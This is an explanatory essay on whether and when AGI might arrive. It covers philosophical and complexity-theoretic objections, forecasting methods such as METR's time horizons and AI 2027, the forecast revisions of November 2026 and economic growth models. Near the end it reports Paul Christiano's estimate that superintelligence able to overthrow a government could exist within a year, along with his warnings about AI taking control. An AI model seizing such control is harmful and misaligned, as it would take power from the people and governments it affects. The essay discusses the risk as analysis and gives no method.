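Searle's Chinese room, an equally famous argument from 1980, is about whether machines can understand, not whether they can do what people do. Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes, and the people outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

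A common reply to Searle's Chinese room is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. Judging whether AGI is possible doesn't require settling this dispute, because Searle assumes from the start that the room answers perfectly. If he is right, a machine could prove theorems and run a company without understanding either. That might matter a great deal for whether the machine has experiences, but the effect on people whose jobs it took would be the same. The thought experiment also doesn't support the prediction, which some people base on it, that a system without understanding will eventually reveal this lack through a stupid mistake. The prediction may be right, but Searle's room never makes such mistakes.

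Dreyfus did make claims about performance. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked the AI of its time, which represented knowledge as explicit facts and rules. An experienced driver brakes when she sees that the car ahead is about to turn, without consulting a rule. She can see this because she has spent years in traffic with a body that can get hurt. Dreyfus thought programmers could never write all of this knowledge down, since they would always need further rules about when each rule applied.

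Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based programs. But neural networks learn patterns from examples without anyone writing down the rules, which is closer to his own account of expertise. A machine can also reach the same result as people by a different method. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching far more chess positions than any person could consider.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) raises the concern about bodies in a different form. It defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment for its own benefit in almost every situation it meets there. Minai thinks this ability depends on how well the agent's form fits its surroundings. For example, a person can climb a staircase that would stop a robot on wheels. He also requires internal drives, such as curiosity and self-preservation, and learning throughout the agent's life.

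None of this makes AGI impossible, and Minai doesn't claim it does. He allows an agent's form to be virtual as well as physical, so his list is more like a set of design requirements for engineers. The requirements are unusual, because a system that did everyone's job perfectly but wanted nothing for itself would not meet them.

### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues are unusual among sceptics in offering a mathematical proof that AGI is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real company. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and her data contain no errors or bias. She can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do.

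"Roughly" is a very low bar here. Each situation, s, is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. Ingenia's program, A, has to satisfy this condition:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the program's chance of success if it picks a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose n is 100 and people would choose only one of two possible behaviours. Guessing succeeds half the time, so with a margin of 1/n², Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 50.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find one reliably, but her chance of finding one must not be negligible.

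Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. A method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps when n is 100 and eight million when n is 200. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ when n is 100 and 10⁶⁰ when n is 200, which no computer could ever finish.

The proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given pairs of an input and a yes-or-no answer, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that this is intractable, given assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

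Suppose that Ingenia did have a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as human behaviour, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat chance, she could conclude that a perfect program exists, and if it didn't, that none exists. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so her fast learning method can't exist.

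Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that companies are wrong to call AGI inevitable. They describe existing systems as "decoys" that seem human until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole. Van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) continues to criticize treating AI systems as theories of cognition, or even as minds.

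The main published reply is Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem. Ingenia's examples are supposed to be records of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on examples from any source that a computer could simulate efficiently, including sources unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn all such sources, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is among those a fast method can't learn.

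To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no fast method can learn to label the photographs, but neural networks had learned to do so by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The underlying mistake is to treat a specific problem as the worst case. Deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions is intractable in general, but easy if no condition involves more than two variables. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges and objects instead of random dots. A learning method with the right built-in tendencies can use this structure to succeed where a blind search would fail.

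Defenders of the theorem could answer that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones designed to be unpredictable. Someone with pen and paper can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the result from examples. But other people couldn't predict it either, so a machine could fail at this and still match human ability.

Guerzhoy points out that if no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level mind, then evolution produced one only by an almost unbelievable stroke of luck. This doesn't directly refute the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from records of human behaviour and took billions of years, but it does count against the broader claim that making a mind is inherently infeasible. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and that AGI may still be too hard to learn from data.

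Existing models also cast some doubt on the theorem. In conversations thousands of characters long, language models give the kind of answer a person might give far more often than random choice would. This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows with length and allows for success at any fixed length. But the theorem's standard for success was only slightly better than chance, and the mistakes found in careful tests don't show that models fail to meet it.

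### What critics of current methods predicted

Critics of the prevailing methods have made predictions that people can now check, but the methods have changed since. In 2021 leading language models were networks trained to continue text. By 2026 developers also trained models with extensive reinforcement learning, had them reason at length before answering, and gave them tools. A critic could therefore have been right about the older method but wrong about what the companies would achieve.

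In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the sceptics' best-known phrase. Guerzhoy takes this as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model can't learn to add whole numbers of arbitrary length. The phrase fairly described how little some early models grasped, but it has proved wrong as a claim about the limits of language models, since no n-gram model could have supplied steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

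Yann LeCun's main claim is that text alone can't teach a machine how the world works. He thinks AI needs a world model, a source of common sense about "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible" (quoted by Minai). His example, in a January 2022 podcast interview, was that an object on a table moves with the table when you push the table. LeCun thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots that had learned mainly from text answered such questions easily. They may have learned only how people talk about tables, but LeCun had predicted that they wouldn't learn even that.

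He also argued that models which produce one word at a time will drift off course in long answers. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal error at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. An error rate of 1% gives a 37% chance of success over 100 steps and a 0.004% chance over 1,000. The formula assumes that the model can't correct its errors, but newer models often notice and fix them, and other programs can catch some of the rest. The first version of the Riemann proof had about 17 million lines. At a rate of one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of finishing it without a mistake would have been about one in 24 million. LeCun's prediction has therefore failed for work a computer can check. It may still be roughly right for something like running a shop, where an error can go unnoticed for months.

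Whether AGI will need to learn from richer experience than text, as he believes, is still an open question. Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it can model a small, tidy world, but not that it could model a real kitchen.

Gary Marcus was already questioning the reliability of neural networks in the 1990s. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but gave it only even ones, which end in 0. When he tried odd numbers, the network still wrote 0 at the end. Marcus concluded that such networks pick up patterns from examples without learning the general rule, and that AI should combine them with symbolic systems, which apply rules exactly.

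In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". That December he predicted that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still make things up, reason unreliably and fall short of AGI. He was right about GPT-4, and GPT-5 and Astra still make things up. His claim that deep learning was hitting a wall held up less well, because models' abilities rose steeply over the next four years.

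Marcus can reply that he expected scale to leave the reliability problem unsolved, and that the companies have since adopted some of the symbolic methods he recommended. The Riemann proof partly supports him. Claude supplied key steps, but people trust the result because Lean, a symbolic system, checked it. But the proof also shows that a language model can work productively with a symbolic system, so the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted may need much less new science than his criticism suggested.

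François Chollet predicted that more data and larger models would add skill without making AI much better at learning something new. Results on the ARC-AGI puzzles supported this until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved most of the first set by reasoning at length. Chollet accepted this as a real advance but expected o3 to score below 30% on the second set, and the version OpenAI released scored about 3%. Later models soon solved most of the second set, and Astra solved most of the third. Chollet seems to have been right that scale alone wasn't enough, but too pessimistic about how quickly developers would find a way to supplement it.

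The objection that has held up best so far concerns continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills after training ends. Developers normally stop updating the numbers inside a model before they release it. Updating them later is risky because a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. Mixing old examples with the new ones helps, but doing that separately for every customer would be expensive, so most products save notes and have the model reread them.

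People who stress this gap expected models to remain capable but unable to learn from experience on the job. No public result has proved them wrong, but that is weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Human brains learn continually, so it is physically possible, and a single new training method ended years of failure on the ARC puzzles. A direct test would give a system an unfamiliar job for a month, with corrections only from its colleagues, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

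## Estimating when AGI might be built

Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires deciding what counts as AGI and estimating how fast AI will improve. Careful forecasters give probabilities instead of a single date. They usually summarize these with a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median can be much later than the most likely year. For example, someone might think 2028 is the most likely year but have a median of 2034, because much of the probability is spread across later years.

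### Surveys, panels and open forecasting sites

The simplest method is to ask the people who build AI. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a combined estimate of an even chance by 2047. Asked when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, they gave an even chance by 2116.

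This 69-year gap is hard to justify, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain it, since both questions were about what would be possible. One guess is that "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a priest, while "task" makes them picture something smaller. The answers also go out of date quickly. A year earlier, the answer to the same question about tasks was 2060. Researchers know a great deal about neural networks, but most of them have no practice in forecasting.

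The Forecasting Research Institute tries to fix this by keeping a standing panel. It puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), and can check their short-term answers against what happens. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a system has to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2047.

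Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%, though multiplying a group's medians is only roughly valid), and an unconditional median would be later. When the panel has been wrong on questions that are now settled, it has usually underestimated progress.

Anyone can make a prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and update it daily. Its two best-known AGI questions each list tests that a single system must pass. For the first, on "weakly general" AI, the tests are a conversational Turing test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. The second, harder question includes a longer Turing test and requires the system to assemble a complicated model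 car. In late July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

A forecast like this can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Somebody has to run all the tests on one system, and companies have little reason to spend effort on a forty-year-old game. The question could therefore stay open for years after a model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though the tests are easier than that proof.

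| What has to happen | Who answered | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four mostly text-based tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 |
| One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI beats top professionals in every desk occupation | Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
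| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from surveying different people in different years, rather than from wording. But the two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey, so wording probably accounts for most of the gap between them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wanted a scale that would last longer than a single test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master most tests, and that scores on one test can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. So METR rated every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

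METR first collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software. Its original set included 66 that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and some research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. It times skilled people on the tasks, then runs each model on them several times. Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results, which has this shape:

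P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A horizon of five hours therefore means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the model itself might need only ten minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures give a b of about 0.58, and the formula then implies a 40% chance of success at tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 22% at tasks that take a full 40-hour week. The model can therefore sometimes complete tasks well beyond its 50% horizon, but the 80% figure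 is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and measures how long the best horizon takes to double. It first found a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update of January 2026, notes that METR had already suspected the horizon had been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but had only six data points. For the update, METR added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones, and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

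These figures conflict mainly because they cover different years. The seven-month trend goes back to 2019 and uses more data, but many of its models predate the training methods now in use. The faster trends describe current methods better, but they are based on few models and could reflect a temporary speedup.

In spring 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". It said measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which take a person longer than that. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate by many hours. This problem had already appeared with Opus 4.5, for which METR's upper limit was over 20 hours, a figure METR attributed to noise. METR could write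 tasks that take a month, but it would also have to pay skilled people to spend a month on each.

### Extending the trend to a month and a year

Suppose the best horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026. A full-time month of work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach a month. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, which takes about 7.0 doublings.

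| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months, summer 2027 | 24 months, spring 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months, summer 2028 | 49 months, spring 2030 |

The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in spring 2026 was 32 hours, every target is one doubling closer, so the dates move earlier by four or seven months, depending on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would reach a work-year around the end of 2027.

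All these dates assume 50% success, and few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the 80% horizon at three hours in April 2026. Reaching a work-month from there takes 5.8 doublings, which would happen by spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months and by autumn 2029 if it doubles every seven. Requiring 80% success therefore delays the work-month by about 10 to 17 months, and requiring 99% would delay it much further.

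METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Their goals are clear and don't change partway through, and a computer can usually score the results. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. A month-long office assignment also depends on knowing who to ask and what went wrong last time, but METR's timings come largely from people new to the task.

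The sum also assumes that whatever drove the trend keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, which can't continue indefinitely because each run needs more chips, electricity and money than the last. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect slower progress. Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training, so companies could expand it quickly by shifting computation to it. Going from 1% of the computation to half is a fiftyfold increase, but it can't be repeated. The post predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, though its author's median estimate was still about three years to AGI.

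Governments or companies might also slow AI down on purpose. But AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time.

A system with a work-year horizon wouldn't be AGI under most definitions either. The measurement would cover only software and a few related kinds of work, and METR starts each run afresh, so the result wouldn't directly show whether the system keeps what it learns. Still, finishing a project that takes a person a year would probably require a lot of learning along the way. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's original study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. That was fair for a seven-month doubling time, but the faster pace since then has weakened the case against those forecasts.

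### Explicit models

Some forecasters build a model with separate inputs instead of extrapolating a single trend. The most influential early example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra used several anchors, ranging from the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, about 10^24 operations, to the computation performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10^41. She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

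Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast using biological anchors had a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. The method states its assumptions, so critics can dispute each one. But its lowest and highest anchors, which are estimates of the computation needed for training, differ by a factor of 10^17, and the date depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor. The largest training runs passed the lowest anchor in 2022 without producing AGI, which counts slightly against the earliest dates the model allowed.

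The AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models the pace of AI research itself. Its first major publication was *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The forecasters thought this course of events the most likely, but Todd notes that their median forecast was later.

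In December 2025 they published a revised model. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives its central dates as May 2031 for an AI that can do nearly all software development by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. The earlier model relied heavily on software improving software. The new one included shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres. Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

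Less than a year later the group moved its dates back to 2027. Models of this kind usually go wrong because a small error in one input becomes a large error in the date. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, a slightly higher estimate of that speedup compounds month after month, so new evidence about one input can move the forecast by years in either direction.

### What insiders expect

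Researchers at AI companies see models months before the public does, so they have evidence that outsiders lack. They also tended to join because they thought AGI was near, and most have a financial stake in the outcome.

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has one of the longest records of forecasting AGI. For more than a decade, starting when few researchers would name a date, he gave it about an even chance by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of his "minimal AGI" at 65% before 2028. His colleague Demis Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 in a July 2025 interview. Hassabis sets a higher bar: a system that could come up with a theory like general relativity from what Einstein knew. The two may therefore disagree less about the next few years than it appears from their dates.

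Insiders' forecasts are hard to check when they don't define AGI. Todd suggests reading company leaders' forecasts of six months as six to 18 months, based on how their recent predictions turned out.

### How past forecasts have done

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite possible. In October 2026, he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everybody had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better.

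| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
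| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most people's forecasts for the two tests were lower than Todd's, and so missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly wrote in 2026 that recent results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The Riemann proof came in November 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date. A mathematician chose the approach, so a strict judge might not count it as AI solving the problem alone, but the survey forecast was still far off.

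Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had improved faster since 2024, but he had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a model's score from 2% to 4% may next take it from 4% to 8%, and later from 10% to 20%, so people who expect another two points each time soon guess too low.

These misses are less independent than they look. AI's results in mathematics, programming and time horizons all improved because the faster trend continued, so a forecaster who was wrong about the trend would have missed on all three. AI beat expectations for eighteen months, but that doesn't prove that forecasters will always underestimate progress. The same people were right that AI would have little visible effect on employment and GDP by now.

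AI researchers have also often expected advances sooner than they came. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them in large numbers. Hinton was partly right about what AI could learn to detect in scans but badly wrong about how that would affect the job.

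Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he described the next five years of AI in a blog post, and Astral Codex Ten found most of it accurate up to early 2025. Astral Codex Ten's writer worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. The misses included a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Some events have happened faster than in the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate then was around $65 billion.

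### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which led several forecasters to predict earlier dates for AGI. METR assessed whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from its use of AI. Anthropic let a small METR team examine its internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees.

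In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's models had climbed it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding.

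In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts again. Forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi, everyone who contributed to the update now expects that milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. Kokotajlo had earlier given such an acceleration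 only about a 4% chance.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not work on the study, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The study measured a speedup but did not establish that it will compound.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimated in 2023 that there was a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's entire output (Patel, 2023, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). By November 2026, he saw a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

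Christiano gave some of his reasons in the second lecture. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that on a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He also thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous ten years. In two months, he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data behind the change. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years.

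Along with his warning about dates, he warned about AI taking control. He had no quantitative model of that risk and no comparable past events to count, so he said any figure would express "someone's subjective opinion". Wiblin (2026) reproduces this remark, from the first lecture, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The same caution should apply to his one in three.

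Thezvi thinks some of these revisions went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also wonders why forecasters needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. I think he has a point, because if one report on one company can move a median by three years, the earlier median must have been fragile, and the new one may be too.

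### Reasons to expect later dates

The METR report itself gives some grounds for skepticism. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to a forecast about the whole industry. METR also acknowledged that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. METR could also have underestimated future progress, if automating more research speeds it up again.

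Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Thezvi notes that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. The unreleased models make that argument difficult to defend.

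Judgement may be a harder limit. Kokotajlo's group and its critics agree that automating research requires good taste in choosing experiments as well as skill in running them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. METR's time horizons and index mostly cover well-specified work, so their trends could continue smoothly even if judgement improved more slowly or hardly at all.

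Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed an earlier Anthropic prediction that very powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. It expected events to have clearly disproved the prediction by the middle of 2027. Redwood still expected that by early 2027 AI would make research engineering about twice as fast and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company's engineer a full day. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, underestimated the recent pace. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

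Other sceptics accept that the models are improving quickly but doubt that society will change as fast. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian in January 2026 that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with far more practical skill in messy real situations. HotNews.ro also quotes him on the "enormous inertia" of the real world. An insurance company that buys an excellent model still has to connect it to old databases, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Such delays are a strong reason to expect full automation of jobs long after AI becomes able to do them, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts about what AI will be able to do in a laboratory, where the company that builds the model also decides how to use it.

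Revenue is more direct evidence for the sceptics. In his interview with Christiano, Dwarkesh Patel discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Customers might need time to adopt better models, and the companies keep some of their best ones private. But the extra progress might also be largely in test scores that matter less to buyers than the companies hope. Revenue has beaten most forecasts so far, so a few slow months wouldn't settle the question.

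Many of the same people made the early 2026 and late 2026 forecasts, looking at the same field less than a year apart. For a decision that depends on the date, I would give real weight both to AGI arriving before 2030 under the cognitive definitions and to it taking until the 2040s. Forecasters who expect shorter timelines have recently been more accurate about test results, while the sceptics have been right about how slowly those results reach the wider economy. The AI Futures Project's latest central forecast will have been wrong if no AI can take over AI research by the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

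## Estimating how far AGI would change human life

Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we wouldn't know how much it would change human life. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% now. They disagree about what AI will be able to do and how much the tasks it can't do will limit overall growth.

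### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

An economy can build more machines by investing more of its output, but it can't produce more workers that way. A factory that keeps buying lathes without hiring anyone ends up with idle lathes. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, the supply of workers would no longer limit production. The economy could use its output to build machines that do those jobs, then use what they produce to build more.

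Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a standard equation, which looks like this with T for the level of technology:

Y = T × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. α can be interpreted as the share of tasks that machines do. If technology, T, improves at a rate g, output per person eventually grows at g ÷ (1 − α). With technology improving by 1% a year, output per person eventually grows by 1.5% a year if machines do a third of the tasks, and by 10% if they do 90%. When machines do everything, α is 1, labour drops out and the equation becomes Y = T × K. Growth then keeps accelerating for as long as technology improves.

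Automating research would have an even stronger effect. More output would pay for more machine researchers, and their ideas would raise output again. In one version of the model, income becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody expects infinite income, but the result implies that growth would accelerate until something missing from the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, stopped it.

New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, account for this with an estimate of how quickly it has happened in the United States. They find that growth would still be "explosive", meaning above 30% a year, if doubling all the machines, including the AI workers, raised output by at least about 60%.

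Erdil and Besiroglu also work out a case in which growth comes without new ideas. Suppose an AI as productive as the average American worker costs $15,000 in hardware and electricity. An economy that invests a fifth of its output would then grow by more than 30% a year just by building more of them. The $15,000 figure depends on a rough guess at how much computation a human brain does, and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, explosive growth would have looked unlikely at 2023 prices. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

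### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) used Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's productivity gain from small changes equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of work, and assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27%. Since labour makes up roughly half of total costs, he used an overall saving of about 14.4%.

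4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

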